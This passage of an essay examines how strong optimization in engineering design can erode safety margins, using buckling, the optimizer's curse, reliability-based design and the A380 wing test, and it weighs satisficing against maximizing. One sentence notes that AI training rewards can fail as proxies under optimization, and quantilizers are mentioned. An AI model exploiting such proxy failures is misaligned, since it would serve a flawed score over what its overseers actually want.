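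### Arrow's theorem and several stakeholders

Hazelrigg's rational designer serves a single decision-maker, though an airliner affects many people. Hazelrigg defended this choice with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem concerns how to combine different parties' rankings, such as those an airline, an airport's neighbors and the passengers might give three designs.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
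|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Fast | Quiet | Roomy |
| Neighbors | Quiet | Roomy | Fast |
| Passengers | Roomy | Fast | Quiet |

Two of the three groups prefer the fast design to the quiet one, two prefer quiet to roomy, and two prefer roomy to fast. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting can't identify a best design.

Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

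- it works for any set of individual rankings;
- it produces a consistent group ranking;
- it follows any preference that everyone shares;
- it ranks two options only by how people rank those two;
- it does not simply adopt one person's ranking.

Hazelrigg concluded that a design can be rationally "best" only from the point of view of one decision-maker. In practice the decision-maker is usually the firm that makes the product, and customers matter through what they are willing to pay.

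Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design, because combining criteria such as weight and cost differs from combining the preferences of several people. An engineer can decide that saving a pound of weight is worth $50, which gives her more information than a ranking would. Their reply is convincing for parts A and B, where one owner bears both the weight and the cost, but less so for the airline and the neighbors, because they are different people.

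Another possibility is to accept a method that breaks one of Arrow's conditions. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, consider the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose first place earns two points and second place earns one. If three engineers rank three designs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the team then drops C, which nobody put first, A beats B by three first places to two. Dym and colleagues call the theoretical consequences of such problems "devastating," but are not convinced that the practical consequences are.

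Requirements avoid the circle because they don't rank designs. The neighbors can set a maximum noise level, the airline a minimum speed and the passengers a minimum amount of room, and any design that meets all three is acceptable to everyone. But there may be no such design, and the list of requirements can hide a bias. Ross, O'Neill and colleagues (2010) point out in *Aligning Perspectives and Methods for Value-Driven Design* that if engineers treat all requirements as equal, stakeholders who ask for more requirements get more weight.

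Choosing one decision-maker gives a consistent ranking but leaves some people out. Hulse and colleagues note that a firm may build features that harm others if it is neither rewarded nor punished for doing so. People who live near an airport don't buy the airliner, so a value model based on its price need not count their lost sleep. A designer can add the harm from noise to the model, but then someone has to decide how much a night's sleep is worth compared with a faster flight, and using a single decision-maker was supposed to avoid that problem.

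### Values that are hard to write down

Even a single decision-maker may be unable to supply an objective function. Ross and colleagues valued more than 190 spacecraft designs with three methods: one based on future income, one on how well several attributes satisfy a stakeholder, and one on costs and benefits. They considered a telecommunications mission, for which a company can at least estimate revenue, and a deep-space observation mission, whose pictures of distant galaxies have no obvious market price. The methods led to very different conclusions, so which design scores highest may depend on the choice of method.

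Quinn gives an example of how value-driven design might trouble a customer. An airline asks for an aircraft with 150 seats, but in the value model, value falls above 120 seats, so the designers deliver a 120-seat aircraft. A supporter of the method could say that the airline was wrong about what it needed, or that the model should have included whatever makes the other 30 seats important. Quinn counts the case as a weakness because the method gives customers no assurance about what they will get.

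A supporter of objective functions can fairly reply that a requirement of 150 seats also expresses a judgment about value. Taken literally, it means that no saving could make up for losing the 150th seat and that a 151st is worth nothing, which few airlines believe. But an airline may know that it needs about 150 seats without knowing what each is worth, and a requirement lets the designers start work anyway.

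Quinn proposes a compromise in which some requirements become "desirements." Each desirement has a desirability curve, so a design that falls slightly short, such as one with 149 seats when 150 are wanted, loses part of its score instead of failing outright. Someone still has to decide the shape of each curve.

### Contracts and safety duties

A customer who pays a supplier to design a part needs to be able to check whether the part meets the contract. The customer can check a requirement of at most 85 pounds by weighing the part, but neither side can show that a part is the best the supplier could make. Hulse and colleagues therefore suggest either revising contracts to allow for value or treating contractual requirements as constraints. Some supporters of value-driven design propose contracts in which the price rises with the value of the product. For example, the customer might pay $50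 for every pound saved, which can also be checked by weighing the part. For qualities that are harder to measure, the two sides would have to trust the value model, and Hulse and colleagues warn that the person who builds the model can shape it to favor a decision already made.

Safety raises a more basic objection. Suppose that leaving out a guard saves a manufacturer $2 million but raises the chance of a fatal accident over the product's life by 1 in 1,000. If the accident would cost the firm $100 million, the expected loss is only $100,000, so a firm that maximizes expected profit leaves out the guard. A larger penalty, or a value for the life itself, could reverse the result. But some people believe that an engineer has a duty to fit the guard whatever the result, and Hulse and colleagues point out that a method based on trade-offs cannot accommodate such duties as objectives.

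Their usual remedy is to treat legal and moral duties as constraints and optimize only among the designs that meet them. They admit that this does not fully satisfy someone who rejects utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Abbas and Cadenbach, who defend expected utility, say that profit-maximizing firms already do this with environmental rules, meeting them without themselves placing any value on the environment. ISO 2394 similarly sets a minimum reliability below which cost savings do not count.

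Some requirements would therefore still be needed even if the critics are right about the rest. A common price per pound could replace the separate weight and cost limits on parts A and B, since those limits mainly served to keep total weight and cost down. A rule about how much load each part must carry without breaking would stay, and both teams would look for savings that still met it.

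## What strong optimization does to a design with fixed margins

A team that must meet a fixed strength rule as cheaply as possible will remove whatever metal the rule doesn't require. This is usually harmless, and it helps keep airliners light. But some of that metal may have protected the structure against a danger the rule doesn't cover. An ordinary designer would probably have left it in place without knowing what it was for, so a strongly optimized structure can be more likely to fail than an ordinary one, even though both meet the same code.

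### Two ways to buckle at the same load

A thin metal panel under compression usually fails by buckling, bending sideways under a load too small to crush the metal. An aircraft panel with ribs along its back can buckle locally, when the skin ripples between the ribs, or as a whole, when it bows. Thicker skin resists rippling and deeper ribs resist bowing, so a designer with a fixed amount of metal has to divide it between them. Moving metal from the ribs to the skin strengthens a panel that would ripple first, and the reverse strengthens one that would bow first. The panel that carries the most for its weight therefore ripples and bows at the same load.

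According to Stroud's *Optimization of Composite Structures*, engineers once designed structures by setting both buckling loads equal to the applied load and solving for the dimensions. Modern programs don't assume that the loads will be equal, but the structures they produce still tend to have several failure modes at the same load.

J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt gave the classic warning about this in "Dangers of Structural Optimization" (1974). When two buckling modes occur at the same load, each makes the other worse, and small imperfections can then greatly weaken the structure. Suppose ripples reduce a panel's resistance to bowing by 30 percent. If the panel ripples at 100 tons and bows at 200, the ripples lower the bowing load to 140, and the panel still holds 100 tons. If both loads are 100, the ripples lower the bowing load to 70, and the panel collapses. Because no real panel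 is perfectly flat, the second panel has slight ripples from the start and will collapse below 100 tons.

In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminum panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with an optimization program that uses ordinary buckling theory. In all five, the final failure showed significant interaction between buckling modes.

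Coinciding modes also remain a problem for optimization programs. Many optimizers combine a structure's buckling loads into a single number, which can make modes appear to coincide when they don't. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026) proposes a way to detect this "fake coalescence." For a column divided into 1,000 elements, the new method gave fundamentally different buckling shapes from the usual method.

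### Koiter's two-thirds law

The Dutch engineer W. T. Koiter worked out in his 1945 doctoral thesis how much strength a small flaw costs. Budiansky and Hutchinson (1966), in *A Survey of Some Buckling Problems*, apply his theory to shells, which are thin curved walls like those of a rocket. For a shell with one buckling pattern, the load just after buckling follows

P/P꜀ = 1 + b(δ/t)²,

where P꜀ is the buckling load of a perfect shell, P is the load it carries once the buckle is δ deep, and t is the thickness of the wall. If b is positive, the shell can carry more as the buckle deepens, and small flaws do little harm. If b is negative, the load drops. A shell that starts with a dent of depth d, in the shape of the buckle, then collapses at a lower load Pₛ:

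(1 − Pₛ/P꜀)^(3/2) = 2.6 × √(−b) × (d/t) × (Pₛ/P꜀).

For shallow dents, the fraction of strength lost is therefore roughly proportional to the dent's depth to the power two-thirds, so even a very small dent causes a large loss for its size. With b = −1, a dent 0.1 percent as deep as the wall is thick reduces the strength by about 2 percent, and a dent of 1 percent reduces it by about 8 percent. To cut the loss to a quarter, the manufacturer has to make the dent one-eighth as deep.

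The table gives the share of the perfect shell's strength that remains. The theory is exact only for very shallow dents, so the last row is a rough estimate.

| Depth of dent, as a share of wall thickness | b = −0.01 | b = −0.1 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 92% | 83% | 68% |
| 100% | 68% | 47% | 25% |

Budiansky and Hutchinson compare b = −1 to the most notorious case, a long thin cylinder under compression.

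If an engineer applies a factor of safety of 1.5 to the perfect shell's buckling load, the shell will carry its limit load as long as it keeps two-thirds of its theoretical strength. With b = −0.01, it can have a dent slightly deeper than the wall is thick. With b = −1, the same factor allows a dent only a ninth of the wall thickness deep. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40 percent of the theoretical buckling load for a perfect dome, so it would have needed a factor of about 2.5.

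Maximizing P꜀ alone can lead to design changes that also make b more negative. For example, ribs on the outside of a cylinder raise its calculated buckling load more than ribs on the inside do. But Budiansky and Hutchinson found that outside ribs also generally make the cylinder much more sensitive to dents. A search for the highest P꜀ would favor outside ribs, although a real, slightly dented cylinder would lose some of their calculated advantage.

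### A column that leans

*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. A square column of length L and width w is fixed at the bottom, free at the top, and carries a weight P. The designer chooses the width and the strength σ of the steel. The stiffness E is the same for all grades of steel, and the cost is strength times volume, or σw²L.

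The column must not be crushed, which requires σw² ≥ P, or buckle, which in the paper's model requires Ew⁴/(4L²) ≥ P. The paper's "naive optimum" meets both constraints with no margin. For a light load, it might be a slender column 20 times as long as it is wide. If the load is 16 times as large and the length is unchanged, the optimum is a stocky column 10 times as long as it is wide.

Now suppose the column leans slightly before anyone loads it. Let θ₀ be this initial lean and θ the lean under load, both in radians. At the naive optimum, the simpler of the paper's two formulas becomes

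P/(design load) = tanh(α(θ − θ₀)) / (α sin θ), with α = 4L/w.

The tanh function describes how the column's resistance to bending rises with the lean and then levels off as the steel yields. The column collapses at the highest load this expression reaches as θ grows. The table gives that load as a share of the design load.

| Initial lean | Slender column (L = 20w) | Stocky column (L = 10w) |
|---|---|---|
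| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 86% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 55% | 67% |

If the design load already includes a factor of 1.5, a stocky column with a lean of 5 in 1,000 can just carry the expected load, but a slender column with the same lean can carry only 83 percent of it. The paper's fuller formula also accounts for compression, which reduces the strength left to resist bending. By that formula, even a perfectly straight column at the naive optimum carries only 62 percent of its design load, because crushing and buckling interact.

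The example also shows that optimization need not lead to a fragile design. When Kouhia and colleagues required the column to carry its load despite the lean, and optimized for both low cost and low sensitivity to imperfections, the best design always used the weakest steel allowed, which resulted in the stockiest column.

That result depends on how the paper measures cost. Any column just strong enough not to be crushed costs PL, whatever its width, so a thick column of weak steel costs the same as a thin one of strong steel. The naive optimum is the thinnest of many equally cheap columns. If the goal were to save weight instead of money, the thick column would be worse than the thin one.

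### Forty members at their limits

Trimming can make a structure less safe even when its parts fail independently, without the physical interaction seen between buckling modes. The engineers Fred Moses and Dan Frangopol warned that the safety factors in design codes usually apply to single elements, such as beams and columns, and don't allow for a structure in which many elements are at their limits at once.

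In an ordinary structure, most elements have strength to spare. A builder who uses the same steel section for forty members has to choose it for the most heavily loaded one, which leaves the other thirty-nine stronger than necessary. An optimizer can size each member separately. Stroud describes an early method that does this with the rule

new thickness = old thickness × stress / allowable stress.

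If a member 10 mm thick is at 60 percent of its allowable stress, the program thins it to 6 mm. Thinning one member can shift load to others, so the program then recalculates the stresses and repeats the process until every member reaches its allowable stress under at least one expected load.

Suppose a member at its limit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failure of any member brings the structure down. If only one member is at its limit and the other thirty-nine each have a chance of one in a million, the structure's chance of failing is about 1.4 in 10,000. If all forty are at their limits and fail independently, it is

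1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰ = 0.0040,

or about 4 in 1,000. The optimized structure is almost thirty times as likely to fail, although every member passes the same check as before.

To bring the whole structure's chance of failing back to 1 in 10,000, each member's chance would have to fall to 1 in 400,000. For a part with the scatter in load and strength from the first reliability index example, that takes about 11 percent more average strength. The extra steel would be modest, but a code that checks members one at a time doesn't require the optimizer to add it.

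The figure of 4 in 1,000 is the worst case for independent members. Real members share loads, so a snowfall heavy enough to break one will probably overload others too. If all forty always failed together, the chance of any failure would still be 1 in 10,000. Venter and Scotti's *Accounting for Proof Test Data in a Reliability Based Design Optimization Framework* distinguishes a series system, which fails when any part does, from a parallel system, which fails only when all of them do. Many structures are partly parallel because neighboring members can take over the load of one that breaks. Optimization tends to reduce this protection as well, since a member needed only after another has failed adds weight without helping the design pass the code's checks when those are done with every member intact.

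### The best of many estimates

Optimizers work with calculated strengths, which contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because an option is more likely to be picked if it was overestimated.

Suppose every design in a set has a true strength of 100, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. An optimizer picks the design with the highest estimate, and the more designs it compares, the further that estimate will be above 100 on average.

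| Designs compared | Average estimate for the winner | True strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |
| 1 million | 149 | 100 |

If the limit load is also 100, none of these designs has any strength to spare. Yet the best of a million appears to nearly meet a factor of safety of 1.5.

The curse is weaker when the designs' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the best one is chosen 73 percent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. With the options three standard deviations apart, the disappointment almost disappears. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

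A satisficer can have the same problem. Suppose she tests designs from this set one at a time and accepts the first with an estimated strength of at least 150. None of them is that strong, so she will search through about 3.5 million designs on average, and the one she accepts will pass only because its strength was greatly overestimated. The expected error depends on how rare a passing estimate is, whether or not she tries to maximize anything. With a standard of 90, most designs would pass and the average error would be small.

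*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best design on a fixed list from searching for any design that is certain to exceed a quality bar. In the search, the designer can easily generate unlimited new candidates. A model that overrates even a few designs can then mislead her, because she can keep generating candidates until she reaches one of those designs.

One remedy is to discount high estimates. If true strengths averaged 100, and both the strengths and the estimation errors had a standard deviation of 10, then on average half of an estimate's excess over 100 would be real, and an engineer should read an estimate of 132 as 116. But to set the discount, she needs to know how large the errors are among designs like the winner, which may differ from the designs on which she tested the model.

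A model can be accurate on average and still fail under strong optimization. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated overall but badly wrong near one end of the range. The model predicts its best result at exactly that end, where the true result is zero. Rewards used in AI training as a proxy for what people want can fail in a similar way.

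Engineers increasingly face this problem because they use surrogates, fast approximate models fitted to the results of slow simulations. Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, searched for better layer thicknesses and ceramics for an electronic power module. A full simulation of one design took about 2.9 hours, so he fitted surrogates to 60 simulated designs and ran optimizers on the surrogates. When he checked selected designs with full simulations, the surrogate's predictions of warping were off by an average of 0.5 percent. But the optimizers had pushed some thicknesses to the edges of the allowed range, where the surrogate's predictions of stress in the ceramic were too low by up to 26 percent.

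Yeh added the new simulations to the data and repeated the process twice, which reduced the error to between 1 and 10 percent. None of the designs he confirmed had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60. The stress figures are only indicative, because they depend on how finely the simulation divides the material.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of searching for airplane wings with a high ratio of lift to drag. A full airflow simulation takes an average of about 30 processor-core hours per wing, while the surrogate, a faster model that approximates it, takes about a second. In one method, the optimizer searched using only the surrogate, and the researchers then simulated the 32 wings with the highest surrogate scores. Only 4 of 10 searches at normal load, and none at low load, produced a wing that the simulation could score.

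Another method used each simulation result to guide the rest of the search. It produced a valid wing in all 10 searches at normal load and in 6 of 10 at low load. Its wings at normal load had an average ratio of 33.0, almost as good as the 33.2 average for the other method's successful searches. The failures occurred in the simulation process, so a wing without a score would not necessarily fly badly. But the surrogate was trained only on wings that could be simulated, and it often gave high scores to wings that could not.

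Programs that predict such failures did little to help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.65 to 0.71 on wings like those in the original data and 0.41 to 0.75 on the wings that optimizers proposed.

### Putting the risk into the problem

Engineers have not responded to these dangers by giving up optimization. Their main answer is reliability-based design optimization, which replaces fixed safety factors with a limit on the probability of failure. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, write the usual form as

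minimize the average cost,
subject to: probability of failure ≤ target.

The optimizer can still remove metal, but only while the calculated probability of failure stays below the target. For the structure with forty members, an engineer can apply the limit to the failure of the whole structure instead of to each member. Trimming a member then uses up part of an allowance that all forty share, so the optimizer will stop well before every member reaches the old limit.

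Engineers can treat imperfections the same way, by including a dent or a lean in the model. In *Shell Buckling*, Bushnell compares minimum-weight designs for a compressed cylinder with ribs and rings.

| What the optimizer assumed | Weight |
|---|---|
| A perfect shell | 31.8 lb |
| A realistic dent, under four versions of the analysis | 39.4 to 41.9 lb |
| A perfect shell under twice the load | 46.8 lb |

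Allowing for a realistic dent made the shell 24 to 32 percent heavier than the perfect one, which nobody could build. It also separated the buckling modes. In the perfect shell, the overall buckling load was close to several of the local buckling loads. In the shells designed with a dent, the overall load was well above the local ones, and in one case it was about twice the design load.

The buckling modes separate because a dented shell bends as soon as it carries any load. If the dent is w₀ deep and the shell would buckle as a whole at a load P꜀, the extra bending under a load P is roughly w₀/(P꜀/P − 1). This equals w₀ at half the buckling load and 9w₀ at 90 percent of it. That much bending would overload the skin and ribs, so an optimizer that accounts for the dent keeps the overall buckling load well above the design load.

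Lillico, Butler and colleagues, in *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, also allowed for an initial imperfection. They designed a panel whose skin ripples first but which still has strength in reserve.

The bottom row of Bushnell's table shows a common shortcut, in which the designer allows for imperfections by increasing the load on a perfect shell. This gave a heavier structure than modelling the dent, but when Bushnell checked it with a more detailed program, it collapsed at a load factor of 0.97, below the required minimum of 1. The edges had given way in a mode that the optimizing program could not predict.

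A limit on the probability of failure ignores how bad a failure is. Two designs that each fail 1 percent of the time look equally good, even if one's failures are far worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a load 0.01 kilonewtons above the allowable strength counts the same as one 100 kilonewtons above it. They recommend measures that depend on the size of the excess, such as the average over the worst 1 percent of cases.

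### Risks outside the model

All of these methods need figures for how much loads, materials and shapes vary. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) studies what happens when those figures come from a limited number of material samples. An optimizer that treats the estimates as exact will trim a part until its calculated reliability just meets the target. If the samples happened to be stronger than average, the part will be too weak. The method in the aircraft rules, which combines a cautious strength value with the factor of 1.5, didn't hit the target consistently either. It made parts too strong or too weak, depending on the target reliability.

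Some researchers propose adding just enough margin to reach the target with a chosen level of confidence, so that more samples allow a lighter part. This accounts for uncertainty caused by limited data, but they do not claim that it covers "unknown unknowns."

A probability model used inside an optimizer may have to leave something out, because calculating failure probabilities there takes so many simulations. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) treats the shape errors in a cylinder with stiffening rings as random, but includes only the two wave patterns that were most dangerous for the initial design. The optimizer then changed the design, which could make another pattern more dangerous, and the paper notes that a finer study would update the patterns at each step. The researchers also left the risk of the rings tipping over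 out of the probability model, and covered it with fixed, conservative limits on the rings' proportions from a British code.

Surrogates speed up the calculation but add errors. In a test in *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026), one surrogate had a relative error of about 4 percent after 500 runs of the full model, and another stayed at around 10 percent. Because of the optimizer's curse, an optimizer that uses such a surrogate to estimate the probability of failure may favor designs whose risk the surrogate underestimates.

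Reliability-based optimization can therefore protect against the dangers that engineers include in the model, if their figures are accurate. It does not protect against dangers they leave out, and it can make those worse by removing spare metal. A probability model of the Hyatt's rods, for example, would have left out the connection that failed.

Physical tests can catch some of what a model leaves out. In a proof test, engineers load each finished part before it enters service and reject any that fail. Without the test, about 2.3 percent of the parts in the first reliability index example, whose strength averages 150, would fail in service. A proof test at 130 rejects about 9 percent of the parts and lowers the failure rate among the rest to about 1.1 percent, assuming the test does not damage them. The test rejects weak parts whether the cause is bad steel, a bad weld or a mistake in the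 drawings, as long as the test load resembles the service load.

Venter and Scotti observe that designers usually get this benefit without counting it. They propose including the proof test in the optimization, so that the program sets the part's design and the test load together and can make the part lighter for the same calculated risk. If an engineer in the example did this with a target of 2.3 percent, the parts that passed would be lighter than parts designed without the test, but no less likely to fail.

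## Does engineering success come from stopping at good enough?

Under a strength rule, an engineer can stop as soon as a part passes, or keep removing metal until it barely passes. Premise 1 of the argument from engineering is that engineers stop as soon as the part passes. Measurements of steel beams in ordinary buildings mostly fit this premise, but the wing of the Airbus A380, the largest airliner ever to carry passengers, does not.

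### Beams at 40 percent of capacity

Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, worked out how much of their strength the beams in real buildings use. Three leading British design firms gave them data on 23 steel-framed buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing. For each beam, they calculated

utilization = actual performance value / maximum allowable value

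for six checks, including bending, buckling and sagging, and kept the highest result. A beam with a utilization of 1 only just meets the code. They left out bracing, beams with missing data and beams that seemed to be overloaded, which left 10,130.

| Average over the 23 buildings | |
|---|---|
| Utilization, counting each beam equally | 0.40 |
| Utilization, weighted by mass | 0.54 |
| Beams with a utilization of 0.20 or less | 39% |
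| Beams with a utilization above 0.80 | 18% |
| Beams in the building's five most common sizes | 78% |

The allowable values already include the code's safety factors, so a beam with a utilization of 0.40 has a margin of safety of 1.5 (1/0.40 − 1), while the code's minimum is zero.

The catalogue of standard sizes explains little of this. On average, a beam has 85 percent of the capacity of the next size up, so an engineer who always chose the smallest size that passed would reach an average utilization of about 0.9. Moynihan and Allwood estimate that this would have saved 1,027 of the 2,823 tonnes of steel in the beams. They blame most of the excess on what the industry calls rationalization, in which an engineer sizes the most heavily loaded beam on a floor and copies it to places where a lighter one would do. Repeating one size makes the steel cheaper to order and cut, and workers on site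 are less likely to mix up the pieces. Labor has become more expensive relative to steel. In Britain, the ratio of fabrication labor costs to material costs rose from 1 in 1960 to 2.88 in 1990.

This complicates premise 1. An engineer who copies a beam to save labor wastes steel, but she may be minimizing cost, in which case the spare strength is a by-product of optimization. One earlier specialist estimated that rationalization stops saving money once it adds more than 5 to 10 percent to the weight, and another put the limit at 20 percent, but neither justified the figure. The beams in the study contained about 57 percent more steel than the leaner versions would have, so cost-cutting probably doesn't account for all of the extra steel.

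Interviews with the engineers also point to ordinary satisficing. Most were surprised that the averages were so low, which suggests that they had not weighed the extra steel against the labor it saved. On one project the expected loads fell, but too late for the team to redesign the beams. The engineer of the building with the highest average utilization, 0.90, reported having enough time to design thoroughly and no late changes. That figure covers only 35 beams on one floor. It shows that tight design is possible in a commercial project, but not how often more time would lead to it.

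### A wing with no margin

On February 14, 2006, Airbus engineers in Toulouse bent the wings of an A380 upward to show that they could hold the required 1.5 times their limit load. According to the Associated Press's *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006), the tips had risen 24.3 feet when the structure ruptured between the engines, at 1.45 times the limit load. The wing was 3.3 percent short of the requirement.

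Airbus had aimed to meet the requirement without exceeding it. Ingenia's *Supersize Wings* describes how design optimization and improved alloys took several tonnes off the wing. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, the head of engineering, as saying that the company's calculations showed "no margin at ultimate load" after a weight-saving program. The calculations predicted the point of failure to within 3 percent, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). But a design with a calculated margin of zero fails its test if the calculation overestimates its strength even slightly.

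The repair was small. FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*, whose headline gives the wrong month for the test, reports that Airbus decided to add strips to some of the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing. On aircraft already built, the strips and their bolts weighed 30 kilograms. Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that Airbus planned to machine the extra metal into the parts themselves for later wings. Airbus did not have to break a second wing, because the company already had enough evidence, Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of its parent company, told Flight International.

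Airbus engineers therefore did what premise 1 says engineers don't do. They kept removing weight until they reached their threshold. They stopped there, and nobody claims that they built the lightest possible wing. But the argument allows only for occasional trimming, and their program removed tonnes of metal and left no calculated margin.

### The price of a spare pound

The two cases differ mainly in how much extra weight costs and how many times a firm can use the same design. Suppose a week of an engineer's time costs $4,000. In that week, she might remove three tonnes of steel from a school at $1,000 a tonne, and the client would lose $1,000. If she spent the week on an airliner, she might remove only 20 pounds. But if each pound costs $50 in fuel over an aircraft's life, that saves $1,000 per aircraft, or $200,000 if the company builds 200.

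A building's owner pays for surplus steel once, and the next building needs a new design anyway. Surplus material in an airliner adds to the fuel used on every flight, and an airline can compare its fuel bill with a competitor's. A few months before the Toulouse test, Boeing had launched the 747-8, a more fuel-efficient version of its largest jet, to compete with the A380.

Premise 1 therefore fairly describes how engineers treat resources that cost little to waste. Where waste is expensive, they keep improving a design after it meets its requirements, and the same firm may do both. An airliner's designers have little reason to search for the lightest possible coat hook if the plane has only a few, but the search may be worthwhile if it has hundreds.

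### Optimization outside the design office

Premise 2 is that engineers succeed because they stop at good enough. The evidence on beams and wings gives this little support. If stopping early caused success, designs with plenty of slack should work and tightly trimmed ones should not, but the A380 went into service with a wing whose calculated margin had been zero. Both the beams and the wing had to meet a strength requirement, and someone checked whether they did.

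A more general objection is that individual engineers may be able to stop at good enough because somebody else does the optimizing. Firms compete, customers buy the better product, and the next generation of engineers starts from the designs that sold. Moynihan and Allwood cite a history of British steel design in which the safety factor fell from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 in the code of 2010. A beam that breaks under 100 tons was allowed to carry 25 tons under the old rule and about 70 under the new one. No engineer had to search for the lowest safe factor, since each could follow the current rule while code writers lowered the factor as steel and theory improved.

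As a rough calculation, suppose ten firms each produce a design, all copy the best one, and then all try new variations on it. Picking the best of ten gives about 3.3 bits of selection. If every round offers as much room for improvement as the last, twelve rounds give about 40 bits, the same as picking the best of a trillion designs at once. Real industries are much less tidy, but engineers who never looked at more than one design each could still end up with a very rare one this way.

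In an online dialogue from September 2021, the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how a cat catches mice. Yudkowsky said that much of what a cat does is closer to looking up a stored pattern than to searching for a plan. The patterns all help catch the mouse because evolution and the cat's own earlier successes and failures adjusted them to do so. Similarly, an engineer who takes a standard beam from a catalogue does little searching, because the people who settled on those shapes did it for her.

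A defender of premise 2 can reply that this outer process is very different from a machine that maximizes a score. It is slow, and the British safety factor took more than a century to fall by about two-thirds. The many firms, regulators and customers involved want different things, so no single faulty measure of success governs the whole process. Each round also puts products into use before the next begins, which gives people a chance to notice mistakes.

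The later history of the A380 wing shows how this correction works. In November 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 and punched holes in the wing. According to Claims Journal's *Factory, Design Flaws Caused A380 Cracks* (2012), engineers repairing the damage found microscopic cracks unrelated to the explosion, which led them to more serious ones up to two inches long. Airbus then changed the alloy of the rib feet, the fittings that join the wing's ribs to its skin. AIN (2012) reports that Airbus used the new alloy on its other aircraft and that the change added no weight. In 2019 inspectors were looking for another set of cracks, according to Fortune (2019), and *Wings* (2025), a directive from the European regulator EASA, covers inspections of the wing's middle spars on every A380.

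The process worked, in that engineers found and dealt with the cracks, but they found the first ones only because they opened up a wing after an unrelated accident. Flaws can also kill people before engineers correct them. Two Lockheed Electra airliners had crashed before engineers learned in 1960 that a kind of vibration nobody had anticipated could destroy the plane's wings.

The objection defeats premise 2 as stated, because much optimization went into the things that engineers accept as good enough. The reply still supports a weaker but useful claim, that people have made very good products without any one agent maximizing a score. That success depends on mistakes being small enough to survive and visible enough to fix, and a rule for when to stop searching doesn't ensure either condition.

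### Requirements as strict as a maximum

According to premise 3, hard tasks in general need no extreme optimization. But one can rewrite any maximization as a requirement. Suppose the highest score any design can reach is M. Then "find the design with the highest score" and "find a design that scores at least M" have the same answers.

The walkway rods show this on a small scale. The 1.35-inch rod is the lightest of the five that passes. An engineer who wasn't trying to optimize would choose the same rod if her specification required a capacity of at least 40.7 kips and a weight of at most 4.9 pounds per foot.

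Knowing that a design meets the requirements is therefore not enough to judge how hard the task was, because difficulty depends on how rare passing designs are. If a fraction p of designs passes, finding one takes log₂(1/p) bits of selection, and a blind search takes 1/p trials on average. The table also gives the search time for an engineer who tries one design a day and for a computer that tries a million a second.

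| Designs that pass | Selection | Engineer | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 2.7 years | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 20 bits | 2,700 years | 1 second |
| 1 in a billion | 30 bits | 2.7 million years | 17 minutes |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 bits | 2.7 billion years | 12 days |

There are still practical differences between the two instructions. To write the requirement "at least M," someone has to know M. If the guess is too high, the search never ends, and if it is too low, the search ends at a lesser design. A faster computer also affects the two searches differently. A maximizer that can check a million designs instead of a thousand picks a rarer one, which raises its selection from 10 bits to 20. A satisficer whose standard lets through one design in 1,000 finishes sooner but still applies about 10 bits. With a satisficer, whoever writes the standard decides how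 much selection takes place. The same idea is behind the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a top fraction of trusted actions.

This advantage is real, but it comes from the standard being modest. A specification that only one design in a trillion meets requires about 40 bits of selection, even if it is described as "good enough". If "extreme optimization" means pushing a score to its maximum, premise 3 is true but not very informative, since a strict enough requirement can be just as selective. If it means selecting something extremely rare, engineers do it all the time.

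### How engineers avoid blind search

Suppose a machine has 100 different parts, each with one correct place. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to arrange them, so the working machine represents roughly 525 bits of selection, yet a mechanic with a manual can assemble it in an afternoon.

The manual is prior knowledge that makes the search unnecessary, whereas most engineering knowledge only narrows it. Suppose one design in a trillion would work, but an engineer knows from experience to look within a family of designs in which one in 1,000 works. Her knowledge has supplied 30 of the 40 bits, and she has to find the other 10 by searching. Often she can instead calculate the answer directly, as with the area of a rod.

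Even without the manual, the mechanic could place the parts one at a time instead of trying whole arrangements, if she can tell whether a part fits as soon as she puts it in place. She would test the first part in up to 100 places, the second in up to 99, and so on. Because she places each part separately, these numbers are added rather than multiplied, for a total of at most 5,050 attempts.

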